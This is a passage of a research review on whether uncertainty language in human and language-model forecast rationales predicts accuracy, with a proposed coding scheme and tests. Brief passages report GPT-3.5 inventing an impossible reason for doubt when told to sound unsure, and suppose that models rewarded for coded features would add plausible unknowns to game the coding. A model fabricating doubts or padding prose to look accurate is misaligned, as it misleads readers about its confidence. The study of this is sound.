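Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked at how people argue as well as which words they use. One of their measures detects comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that can supply a base rate. In a 2019 tournament, forecasters predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, whereas another took a step towards a base rate by noting that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

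The researchers also used software to score integrative complexity, which is how far a text recognises different perspectives and connects them. It has two components. Dialectical complexity reflects arguments that conflict, often marked by "however", and elaborative complexity reflects arguments that support each other, often marked by "moreover". The table shows how some of these measures, averaged for each person, correlated with accuracy:

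| Measure | 485 paid online workers | Good Judgment Project (1,948 yearly records) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | .18 | .32 |
| Integrative complexity | .17 | .28 |
| Dialectical complexity | .20 | .28 |
| Tentative words | .17 | .03 |

The Good Judgment Project was a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for an earlier tournament. Comparison classes and complexity predicted accuracy in both datasets, but tentative words predicted it only among the online workers.

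The project also randomly assigned people to probability training and to teams. Both improved accuracy, but after adjusting for length, training reduced tentative words by about 0.4 per 100 words, while teamwork increased them by about 0.2. More tentative wording is therefore not a dependable sign of better forecasting, even among people answering the same questions.

Dialectical complexity is the closest of these measures to caveats and alternative scenarios, because "however" often introduces a reason why the forecast might be wrong. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues cite earlier research in which dialectical complexity was associated with lower confidence and less extreme views, and elaborative complexity with the opposite. Forecasts closer to 50% might therefore show more dialectical complexity, but the researchers didn't test this.

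Longer rationales also tend to score higher on complexity and comparison classes. Among the online workers, both measures correlated with word count at above .70. Comparison classes and dialectical complexity still predicted accuracy significantly better than word count did, so length can't fully explain their link to accuracy.

### Sixty patterns scored by a language model

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to recognise reasoning that word lists would miss. They returned to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts and kept each person's first rationale on each yes/no question if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales, half of them no longer than 35 words.

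They wrote plain-language definitions of 60 reasoning patterns and recorded in advance whether they expected each to go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. GPT-4o then read the question, the resolution rules, the forecast and the rationale, and scored every pattern:

- 0 if there was no evidence of it
- 1 if the evidence was incomplete or mixed
- 2 if the pattern was clearly present

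The researchers dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. They combined the other 50 into a composite score with LASSO, a form of regression that gives weak predictors a weight of zero. To avoid overstating the method's performance, they always fitted the weights on one part of the data and calculated the scores for another.

Their accuracy measure for a single forecast compares it with the crowd. If $p$ is the forecast, $c$ is the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by other people and $o$ is the outcome, the measure is

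$$(c - o)^2 - (p - o)^2$$

Suppose the crowd gives an event 60%, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens. The forecaster scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12, and any score above zero beats the crowd. For a forecaster's accuracy over a whole season, the researchers averaged Brier scores standardised within each question. The composite correlated with both measures more strongly than a score built in the same way from older text-analysis tools:

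| Score | Correlation with accuracy, per forecast | Correlation with accuracy, per forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 60-pattern composite | .19 | .51 |
| Older text-analysis tools | .06 | .39 |

A correlation of .19 accounts for less than 4% of the variance in accuracy, and one of .51 accounts for about 26%. The correlation is higher for forecasters largely because averaging over many forecasts reduces the effect of luck, which can make a single forecast look bad even when its probability was right, as when an event with a 10% chance happens.

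The comparison with the older tools favours the composite, because GPT-4o saw both the forecast and the rationale, while the older tools analysed only the rationale. If GPT-4o read a vague rationale beside a forecast of 2%, it might score the writer as extremely confident because of the number. Some of the composite's advantage may therefore come from the stated probability, and the study doesn't show how much the prose would contribute on its own.

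The composite is mainly useful for identifying bad forecasts. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, average accuracy rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third-lowest, then improved little. Many people in the tournament wrote only a sentence or two, and some of the weakest rationales may have been careless. Language models seldom write so little, so the patterns may be less useful for telling their good forecasts from their bad ones.

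One pattern, called Forecast and Rationale Align, compares the words with the number. A forecast fits this pattern if the outcome its rationale treats as most likely also gets the highest probability, and if the uncertainty in the wording fits the stated probability. The pattern had the largest positive weight in the composite, both per forecast and per forecaster, so people whose words matched their numbers tended to be more accurate.

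However, this pattern combines two different failures. Someone who argues for No and then enters 90% has probably made a mistake with the form, while someone who writes "almost certainly" beside 65% has chosen too strong a word. GPT-4o also found the pattern in nearly every rationale, so it is little help in judging how well the wording matches the probability in ordinary cases.

### Why kinds of uncertainty language need separate scores

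Seven of the patterns concern how people express certainty or uncertainty. The table's last two columns come from a regression that includes all 50 remaining patterns and word count. They show how accuracy changes when a pattern's score rises by one standard deviation and the other variables stay the same. Positive numbers mean better accuracy.

| Pattern | What GPT-4o looked for | Expected effect | Per forecast | Per forecaster |
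|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario Reasoning | A structured account of several possible outcomes | Positive | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Wildcards | Rare events that would greatly change the expected outcome | Positive | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Conditions to Update | Future conditions that would make the writer change the forecast | Positive | −0.002 | −0.009 |
| Speculative Terms | Speculation with words like "could" or "might" | Negative | −0.009 | −0.033 |
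| Guessing | A statement that the forecast is mainly a guess | Negative | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Extreme Confidence | Claims that something will or won't happen, or is nearly certain | Negative | −0.024 | −0.019 |
| Wallowing in Uncertainty | A complaint that the situation is too complex to forecast accurately | Negative | 0.000 | 0.019 |

The two columns use different accuracy scales, so their numbers can't be compared directly to judge which effect is stronger. Chance could easily produce per-forecaster figures smaller than about 0.01, judging by how widely forecasters' accuracy varies.

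Scenarios and wildcards had almost no relationship with accuracy once the regression included the other patterns. Their simple correlations with accuracy were not negative either, so forecasters who described alternatives did not tend to be less accurate. This fits Schoenegger and colleagues' finding that asking models for scenarios did not clearly improve their forecasts. Conditions to Update and Guessing also had no weight in either composite.

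Extreme Confidence had the largest negative weight in the composite for single forecasts, but a similar pattern, Inevitable or Impossible, was associated with better accuracy (0.017 per forecast and 0.046 per forecaster). The first pattern may capture bluster and the second justified certainty, for example when a deadline is about to pass. The difference could also be a statistical artefact. If GPT-4o often scores the same sentence highly on both patterns, each coefficient describes only what remains after the regression accounts for the other pattern.

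Speculative Terms were associated with worse accuracy, although Zong and colleagues found more uncertain wording among skilled forecasters. The measures differ in what they count. "It seems unlikely" weakens a claim but still shows which outcome the writer expects, whereas "A deal could happen" is compatible with almost any probability. A measure that treats both as hedging would group careful estimates with statements that give no estimate.

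Karvetski, Huang and colleagues expected the pattern Wallowing in Uncertainty to mark worse forecasters, but its simple correlation with forecaster accuracy was positive (+.12). Of the 36 patterns that had clearly significant correlations with forecaster accuracy, it was one of only two that went against the prediction.

The study didn't test why. People who admit that a situation is hard to predict may choose less extreme probabilities, which would help because overconfidence is common in these tournaments. They may also update their forecasts more often, which the season measure rewards. The measure for single forecasts covers only the first attempt, and its coefficient was zero, so admitting the difficulty may indicate a careful person but not an accurate forecast. In that case, it would help little in choosing between forecasts by the same model.

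Apart from Extreme Confidence, all these patterns involve some kind of uncertainty. Their per-forecaster coefficients add up to zero:

$$0.007 + 0.009 - 0.009 - 0.033 + 0.007 + 0.019 = 0$$

Speculation was associated with worse accuracy, while complaints about complexity were associated with better accuracy. Because such associations cancel out, the regression predicts average accuracy for someone one standard deviation above average on all six measures of uncertain language. A researcher who combined the six into a single score could wrongly conclude that uncertain language is unrelated to accuracy.

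Speculative Terms and Extreme Confidence were both associated with less accurate individual forecasts, but subtracting certain words from uncertain ones counts them in opposite directions. A rationale that contains both speculation and an overconfident claim could therefore get the same net score as one that contains neither.

*Who Saw It Coming?* uses a net score of this kind, with the word lists described at the beginning. It is an exception among these studies because the forecasts in its experiment come from Claude and ChatGPT. The prompts told each model to act as an experienced, young or neutral economist and gave it data up to one of four dates. The experiment was mainly meant to measure how much the experienced and young roles differed in their forecasts of US inflation in 2021. The experienced role gave higher forecasts at the early dates.

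This design can show whether a role changes a model's wording, but it is poorly suited to showing which wording predicts accuracy, because all the forecasts concern one episode. If one role's forecasts came closer to actual inflation, any verbal habit that the role encouraged would seem to predict accuracy, even if the two were unrelated. For example, a model told to act as a veteran economist might hedge more only because it associates veterans with caution.

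None of the 60 patterns is about stated unknowns, such as the unpublished load test in the bridge forecast. The pattern Wallowing in Uncertainty covers only general complaints about uncertainty. Another pattern, Levels of Confidence, covers doubts about particular steps in an argument, but it was so rare that the researchers dropped it. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether forecasts that name a missing fact are more or less accurate.

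### How well scorers agree, and what human readers reward

To check the scoring, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score all the rationales as well. They measured its agreement with GPT-4o by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share that chance would produce. Across the 60 patterns, kappa was .59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the researchers combined scores of 1 and 2 into "present", the models agreed 82% of the time, with a kappa of .56. Chance would have produced about 59% agreement on these combined scores, according to the formula.

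The models' agreement averaged a kappa of .59 but varied widely by pattern. They agreed well on whether a rationale used statistics or opinion polls. For some other patterns kappa was below .20, so two models may not agree about a subtle pattern like Wallowing in Uncertainty. The composite was less sensitive to the choice of model. With Gemini's scores, it correlated with accuracy at .15 per forecast and .54 per forecaster.

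Scores also depended on which other patterns were in the prompt. When GPT-4o scored each pattern in a separate request for a sample of 500 rationales, only 59.6% of the scores matched the originals. The change was extreme for Forecast and Rationale Misalign, the reverse of the alignment pattern. GPT-4o gave 497 of the 500 rationales the top score when it scored that pattern alone. The full list apparently helps the model distinguish similar patterns, so anyone who uses only a few of them in another project would need to check the scores again.

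Human readers had trouble agreeing too. In the tournament's last season, forecasters read other people's rationales and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5, guided by a checklist from the project's training. Kappa between pairs of raters averaged only .24. The researchers compared these ratings with the composite on 5,190 rationales that had at least three ratings each:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, per forecast | Correlation with accuracy, per forecaster |
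|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | .07 | .40 |
| 60-pattern composite | .23 | .50 |

The difference was statistically significant per forecast but not per forecaster (p = .097). The composite again had an advantage, because GPT-4o was given the probabilities and the raters weren't. In addition, the raters were judging usefulness, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

Length strongly influenced the human ratings, which had a correlation of .62 with the square root of word count. Accuracy had a correlation of only −.03 with the same measure. Raters also gave almost no weight to Extreme Confidence, the pattern that most strongly predicted lower accuracy. If readers judge model forecasts in the same way, a model could make its rationales more persuasive by lengthening them, without changing its forecasts.

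### Testing the scores on new questions

The tournament ended in 2015, but GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023. The data may therefore have included the outcomes of many of the questions, which could have led GPT-4o to rate rationales more harshly when the forecast was wrong. To rule this out, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues applied the same composite, without refitting its weights, to 42,809 rationales that met their criteria from a study whose questions resolved in summer 2025.

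These forecasters gave a median and a range for a quantity rather than the probability of an event, so the researchers had to adapt five of the pattern definitions. For alignment, for example, GPT-4o checked whether the uncertainty in the wording matched the width of the range.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, per forecast | Correlation with accuracy, per forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, original tournament | .19 | .51 |
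| Composite, new questions | .16 | .46 |
| Human ratings, new questions | .19 | .33 |

The composite did almost as well on the new questions, so memorised outcomes can't explain most of its success. Here, human ratings of helpfulness predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the composite did, so the large gap in the original tournament doesn't hold everywhere. Length again correlated closely with the human ratings (.53), this time more than any of the patterns did.

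This test covers only the composite, not the individual patterns, so it doesn't show whether Wallowing in Uncertainty would again be associated with better forecasters. GPT-4o's input also still included the numerical forecasts, so it's unclear how much of the signal comes from the prose.

In the original tournament, forecasters' past accuracy predicted their accuracy in the next season clearly better than the composite did, with an average correlation of .70 against .55. For single forecasts, the composite was slightly better (.16 against .13). Keeping only the forecasts with the highest composite scores did little to improve the crowd's median, which is already resistant to a few bad forecasts. A rationale is most useful for judging a forecaster with no track record, but a model can quickly build a record of hundreds of scored forecasts.

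These correlations do not show whether adopting the patterns would make anyone more accurate. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence by comparing 214 newcomers randomly assigned to the project's training with 199 untrained ones. The trained group wrote longer rationales with more statistical reasoning and facts. It also scored higher on Scenario Reasoning and Conditions to Update before the researchers adjusted for length.

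Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate, with average standardised scores of −0.12 and −0.13. Training may still help, since it was associated with better accuracy in the larger sample that Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues analysed. But the newcomers' result shows that people can learn to write more like good forecasters without forecasting noticeably better. A prompt that tells a model to include scenarios and conditions for updating could likewise change its writing without noticeably improving its forecasts.

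## Coding uncertainty language in model forecasts

Coding the prose of forecasts takes far more work than collecting their probabilities. The case for doing it rests on four premises:

1. The prose contains information that the stated probability lacks.
2. Coders can extract this information reliably.
3. The wording depends on the particular forecast, not just on the model's usual style.
4. Readers act on the wording.

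Using codes to correct a probability requires only the first three. The fourth is a separate reason to study the prose, because readers who act on uninformative wording may make worse decisions than if they had seen only the number.

No published study appears to code hedges, alternative scenarios and stated unknowns in model forecasts and compare all three with the stated probabilities. The evidence for the premises therefore comes from studies with other aims.

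### What a stated probability can leave out

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* distinguishes between expressions of uncertainty that report an existing estimate and those that help form the estimate as the model writes. If a model has already produced an estimate of 80% and adds "probably" to match, the word gives no further information. The prose is informative only if it includes something the number doesn't fully reflect.

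One reason to think this happens is that models' probabilities are often incoherent. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 invented scenarios, such as a student taking an exam. They asked for the probability of the good outcome and, separately, for the probability of the bad one. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two answers in percent, their score is

$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-) = s^+ + s^- - 100$$

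A coherent model would score zero. These are the averages for six of the models:

| Model | Skew | Sum of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 | 116.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +13.1 | 113.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | 110.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.2 | 104.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 | 94.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | 92.3% |

When a scenario gave the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated it correctly. The models were incoherent only when they had to estimate the probability themselves. In another test, the researchers gave five models progressively stronger evidence for or against an outcome. The probabilities should have moved steadily in one direction, but they reversed at rates between 27% and 47%.

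Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimism and a negative one pessimism, but the formula doesn't support those labels because swapping $s^+$ and $s^-$ leaves the score unchanged. A model scores +10 whether it gives success 60% and failure 50% or the reverse. Their opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, would count as pessimistic. The score instead shows whether a model gives too much or too little probability to whichever outcome the question names.

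Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, found signs of the same incoherence in forecasts of real events. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi. For 100 events, they asked five models separately for the probability of Yes and the probability of No, then averaged the two implied probabilities of Yes. This reduced calibration error for four of the models. The incoherence mostly disappeared when a model listed all the outcomes in a single response. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to roughly 100% for over 99% of events.

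A small mismatch between a hedge and a stated probability may come from the wording of the question. Suppose a model gives a bridge an 80% chance of reopening when asked if it will reopen, but a 30% chance of staying shut when asked if it will stay shut. The second answer implies a 70% chance of reopening, so the average forecast for reopening is 75%. If the model also says the bridge will "probably" reopen, researchers should compare that word with the average.

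When a model's stated probabilities are incoherent, its written explanation might contain information they lack, but the incoherence doesn't show that it does. Cho and Koshiyama did not study written explanations. Dai and colleagues gave their calibrator the rationales of real forecasts, and its accuracy barely changed. This is still the most direct evidence on the first premise.

### Why counting words fails

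The cheapest way to code uncertainty is to count words. By the formula in *Who Saw It Coming?*, a rationale of 120 words with six hedging terms and one certainty term scores

$$\frac{6 - 1}{120} \times 1000 \approx 41.7$$

Four of the six hedging terms could come from a sentence that only restates the rules, such as "This question resolves Yes if the bridge reopens before 1 March and No if it stays shut, whether or not both lanes open." The list of hedging terms includes "question", "if" and "whether". It also includes "but" and "however", which could be the other two. The certainty term could be "confident" in "I am not confident", and the only real expression of doubt would then lower the score.

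Automatic extraction of phrases can go wrong in similar ways. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the uncertainty markers in GPT-4o's answers to science exam questions, and the list includes "because" and "can". The average probability is 1.00 for "pretty sure" but 0.74 for "I'm pretty sure", a difference that is hard to explain by their meanings.

A language model that reads whole sentences can avoid such errors, but what it extracts depends on its instructions. Liu and Cohan told their extractor to pick out hedges that would fit into any sentence on any topic. That rule is sensible for "probably" and "I could be mistaken", but in forecasts it would exclude every specific unknown, such as "The city has not published the January load test", which applies to only one bridge.

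Coders should also label a passage's function, such as hedging, rather than estimate how confident it sounds. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, five people's confidence ratings for "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" ranged from 45 to 65. All five would probably have agreed that the sentence contains a hedge.

### Ratings of whole rationales in Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena comes closest to coding uncertainty in real model forecasts. Yang and colleagues gave each model the same news summaries and current market prices, and recorded its probabilities and a rationale. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the reasoning from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Three of these concern the choice of sources, the evidence taken from them, and how the model combined it. The other two are relevant here:

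| Score | Recognition of uncertainty | Fit between reasoning and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Explores several specific uncertainties and quantifies their effect on the probabilities | Every probability follows mathematically from the evidence and its weights |
| 4 | Discusses relevant uncertainties but doesn't fully quantify their effect | One or two probabilities need more explanation |
| 3 | Treats uncertainty in a generic or superficial way | Some probabilities seem somewhat arbitrary |
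| 2 | Makes vague statements without substance | Probabilities are largely disconnected from the evidence |
| 1 | Ignores uncertainty or gives a one-sided analysis | Probabilities are completely arbitrary |

The uncertainty scale rightly separates specific statements from stock ones, but it always gives more discussion a higher score. A 99% forecast made the day before a near-certain event might have no serious uncertainties to discuss, but it would still score low. The second scale measures whether the reader can see where the probability came from, but not whether a word such as "probably" fits that probability.

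To check the judge, people rated 170 of the predictions with the same rubric, without seeing which model wrote them or how the judge had scored them. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.44 points for uncertainty and 0.37 for fit, and over 94% were within one point. Yang and colleagues consider this close agreement, but random scoring could produce similar figures. If the human and the judge each ignored the rationales and randomly gave half of them a 3 and half a 4, their scores would differ by 0.5 points on average and never by more than one. The real scores were probably more spread out, which would make the agreement more impressive. A correlation or Cohen's kappa would have shown whether the agreement was better than chance.

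These are the ratings for all 11 models, with their Brier scores on the benchmark's full set of 1,367 events:

| Model | Recognition of uncertainty | Fit between reasoning and prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 3.94 | 3.97 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 3.94 | 3.66 | 0.187 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.90 | 3.58 | 0.188 |
| o3 | 3.87 | 3.78 | 0.188 |
| Grok 4 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
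| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.95 | 3.92 | 0.193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.75 | 3.39 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.74 | 3.67 | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 2.96 | 2.59 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.14 | 2.14 | 0.208 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.87 | 2.37 | 0.219 |

Across the 11 models, both ratings correlate at about −0.85 with the Brier score, so models with better ratings made smaller errors. But this correlation comes largely from the gap between the three weakest models and the rest. Among the other eight, the correlation for the uncertainty rating weakens to about −0.49, which chance could easily produce with so few models.

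Yang and colleagues don't report whether any single model made smaller errors when its rationales were rated higher, or whether the ratings predicted error once the stated probability was known. The market prices complicate such a test because a model could take its probability mostly from the price and write its rationale mostly about the news. The rationale and the probability might then differ for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

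One of their examples shows why a code needs to record more than whether a rationale mentions an uncertainty. Two models forecast a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, and both mentioned problems with Madrid's line-up and its adjustment to a new coach. GPT-4o treated these problems as reasons to raise the chance of a draw and gave Madrid a 70% chance of winning. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that other factors outweighed them and gave Madrid 79%. The two rationales would score about the same on a count of uncertainties.

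### House style

Prompts and training can determine how a model expresses uncertainty. One prompt in *MetaFaith* (2025) lists hedges with a confidence for each, such as 0.87 for "highly likely", 0.71 for "likely" and 0.21 for "unlikely". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* trains models to use similar correspondences. If a forecasting model followed such a list, its hedges would only restate its probability in words.

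Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a study in which models explained probabilities less often when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If forecasting models do the same, a rationale about a war might contain fewer useful details than one about a football match, even if the evidence is equally strong.

A model told to express doubt may also invent a reason for it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, instructed models to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure when explaining an answer. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Forecasting prompts that require a list of unknowns could likewise lead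 a model to invent some.

Training affects the numbers a model gives as well as its wording, and the effect can differ between model families. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and found that it lowered Skew in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. So the influence of training is not by itself a reason to prefer numbers to words.

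Variation in wording can come from the model or from the forecast, and it is useful to measure how much comes from each. Cho and Koshiyama did this for Skew and found that the choice of model accounted for 35% of the variance, the scenario for 24% and the subject area for 4%. Researchers could do the same for the number of stated unknowns. If nearly all the variation came from the choice of model, the number would mostly reflect style. If much of it came from the question, the number might contain information about the forecast, although some questions could lead to more caveats than others regardless of the forecast.

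### What readers do with the wording

Steyvers and colleagues found good evidence that people act on hedges. In their experiments, 301 people read a model's answer to a factual question, with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The participants did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities. The table shows how well each measure separated correct from wrong answers (0.5 is chance level) when the models wrote their usual explanations.

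| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the models' token probabilities. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In the next experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were clearly less confident after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". They were more confident after longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Differences in content may partly explain the effect of the wording, because the models that had to sound unsure often added reasons for doubt.

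The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because few of them knew enough to correct the model. Similarly, good hedges might help readers of a forecast decide when to wait or pay for more research, even if they couldn't make a better forecast themselves.

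All of this concerns older models answering factual questions. More importantly, the readers saw no stated probability. Someone who sees "80%" beside "I am not sure" might ignore the words, assume a probability below 80%, or take the words as a sign that the forecast could soon change. Researchers could test this by showing some people only the number and others the number with different rationales.

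### Asking for a range instead

To learn how well the evidence supports a probability, it seems simpler to ask the model for a range, such as 65–90%, or for a second number.

The confidence ratings that Dai and colleagues collected were not reliably related to error, but a better-defined range might work better. For instance, researchers could have the model give a range for what its own forecast will be in a week, then check how often the later forecast falls within that range.

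A range still doesn't show the reason for the doubt. Suppose two forecasts about a bridge both give 80% with a range of 65–90%. The first range is wide because the city won't publish a load test until tomorrow, and the second is wide because nobody has collected good data on similar bridges. A bus company should wait a day in the first case, but waiting would be pointless in the second. Coding also works on existing forecasts, for which nobody can now request a range under the same conditions.

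Despite these advantages, coding still needs to be compared with using a range, which takes less work. If a range predicts errors and later changes as well as the codes do, only the reasons that coding records make it worth the effort.

### Rewarding the coded features

If developers learn that forecasts with specific unknowns are more accurate, they may reward models for including them. The models could then add plausible unknowns to every forecast, and coding for unknowns would no longer help identify the accurate ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that something similar has already happened to explanations. People tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may have made models' explanations more convincing than the accuracy of the answers justifies.

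Models can change their prose without forecasting better. Yang and colleagues tried a prompt that drew out more structured reasoning than their benchmark's usual three sentences. The change in Brier score was insignificant for all 12 models, ranging from −0.019 for Grok 4 to +0.014 for Llama 4 Scout.

The objection applies to using codes as a reward or a public ranking, but it is much weaker against a study of forecasts from models whose developers never used the codebook. Rewarding accurate conditional forecasts would be harder to exploit. If a model names the load test as an unknown, it can give one probability that the bridge will reopen if it passes and another if it fails. Once the city publishes the result and the bridge either reopens or doesn't, researchers can compute a Brier score for the forecast that applied. A model would gain nothing by naming irrelevant unknowns, because its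 best forecast would be the same whatever the answer.

### A codebook

A coder could record four things about each passage that expresses uncertainty:

- **Type:** hedge, caveat, alternative scenario or stated unknown.
- **Specificity:** specific to this forecast, or stock.
- **Direction:** whether the passage makes Yes or No more likely, could do either, or does neither.
- **Attached probability:** any number or probability word that the forecast gives to the scenario or unknown, copied without conversion.

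Here is a short invented forecast on whether a parliament will pass a water bill by 30 June:

> Probability: 70%. The bill will probably pass, because the coalition holds 58 of the 100 seats. There is about a 20% chance that the Farmers' Party leaves the coalition, and the bill would then likely fail. The Greens may abstain, which would make the bill easier to pass. The speaker has not said whether the final vote will take place before the summer recess. Politics is always unpredictable.

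| Passage | Type | Specificity | Direction | Attached probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | Hedge | Not applicable | Yes | None |
| The Farmers' Party leaves | Alternative scenario | Specific | No | "about a 20% chance", then "likely" to fail |
| The Greens abstain | Alternative scenario | Specific | Yes | "may" |
| The date of the final vote | Stated unknown | Specific | Either | None |
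| "Politics is always unpredictable" | Caveat | Stock | Neither | None |

The codes allow a rough test of whether a forecast is coherent. If "likely fail" means a 20% chance of passing, then the stated 70% implies an 82.5% chance if the Farmers' Party stays, which is reasonable for a coalition with 58 seats.

Coders should skip sentences that only restate the question. They should record a hedge inside a scenario, such as "may" in the sentence about the Greens, in the last column, because giving it its own row would count it twice. They should also record whether the prompt required a scenario or a list of unknowns.

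Direction refers to whether a passage points towards Yes or No, not whether it supports the outcome the model expects, because coders should not see the forecast probability. Researchers can add the probability afterwards to identify the passages that count against the expected outcome.

### A test of whether the codes add anything

Seeing the forecast probability may change how coders read the prose. "The Greens may abstain" could seem a serious doubt beside 55% and a formality beside 98%. Someone other than the coders should remove the probability, including from sentences such as "I therefore settle on 70%". Probabilities attached to scenarios can also reveal the forecast, so coders should see them only after completing the other three columns. At least two coders should code the same sample independently. Kappa should be calculated separately for each column, because coders may agree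 well on type but poorly on specificity.

The model should answer each question many times, perhaps 20. Because the facts are the same in every run, researchers can check whether runs with more stated unknowns also have probabilities closer to 50%, without differences between topics affecting the comparison. If the unknowns change completely from run to run while the probability stays at 80%, the forecast probably doesn't depend on them.

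Half of the runs should give the probability before the rationale, and half should give it after. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it writes an explanation to support it, which makes the explanation too assertive. If that happens in forecasts, rationales that follow the probability should contain fewer scenarios that count against it. The comparison is harder to interpret for models that reason before responding, because they may settle on a probability before writing either part.

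Longer rationales have more room for every kind of passage, so the analysis has to account for length as well as topic and model. It also has to account for the stated probability itself, because Brier scores tend to be larger near 50%, and anything that is more common there will seem to predict error. One way to do this is to fit

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = a + (b + c\,u)\log\frac{p}{1-p} + d\,v$$

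where $p$ is the stated probability, $u$ is the number of specific unknowns, and $v$ is the number of scenarios that favour Yes minus the number that favour No. If the forecasts are calibrated and the prose adds nothing, then $b$ is 1 and the other three coefficients are zero. A negative $c$ means that forecasts with more unknowns should be closer to 50% than they are. With $c$ = −0.2, for example, an 80% forecast with two specific unknowns should be about 70%. A positive $d$ means that the model gives too little weight to its own scenarios.

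Researchers should fit the coefficients on some questions and check on others whether the corrected forecasts have a lower Brier score. They should make the same check with a stated range and with the variation between repeated runs, which take much less work to collect than codes.

Testing whether forecasts with a specific unknown come true less often requires many questions, because 20 runs of one question share a single outcome. If forecasts of 80% come true 70% of the time with a specific unknown and 90% of the time without one, about 60 questions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the rates are 77.5% and 82.5%, it would take about 1,000 in each group.
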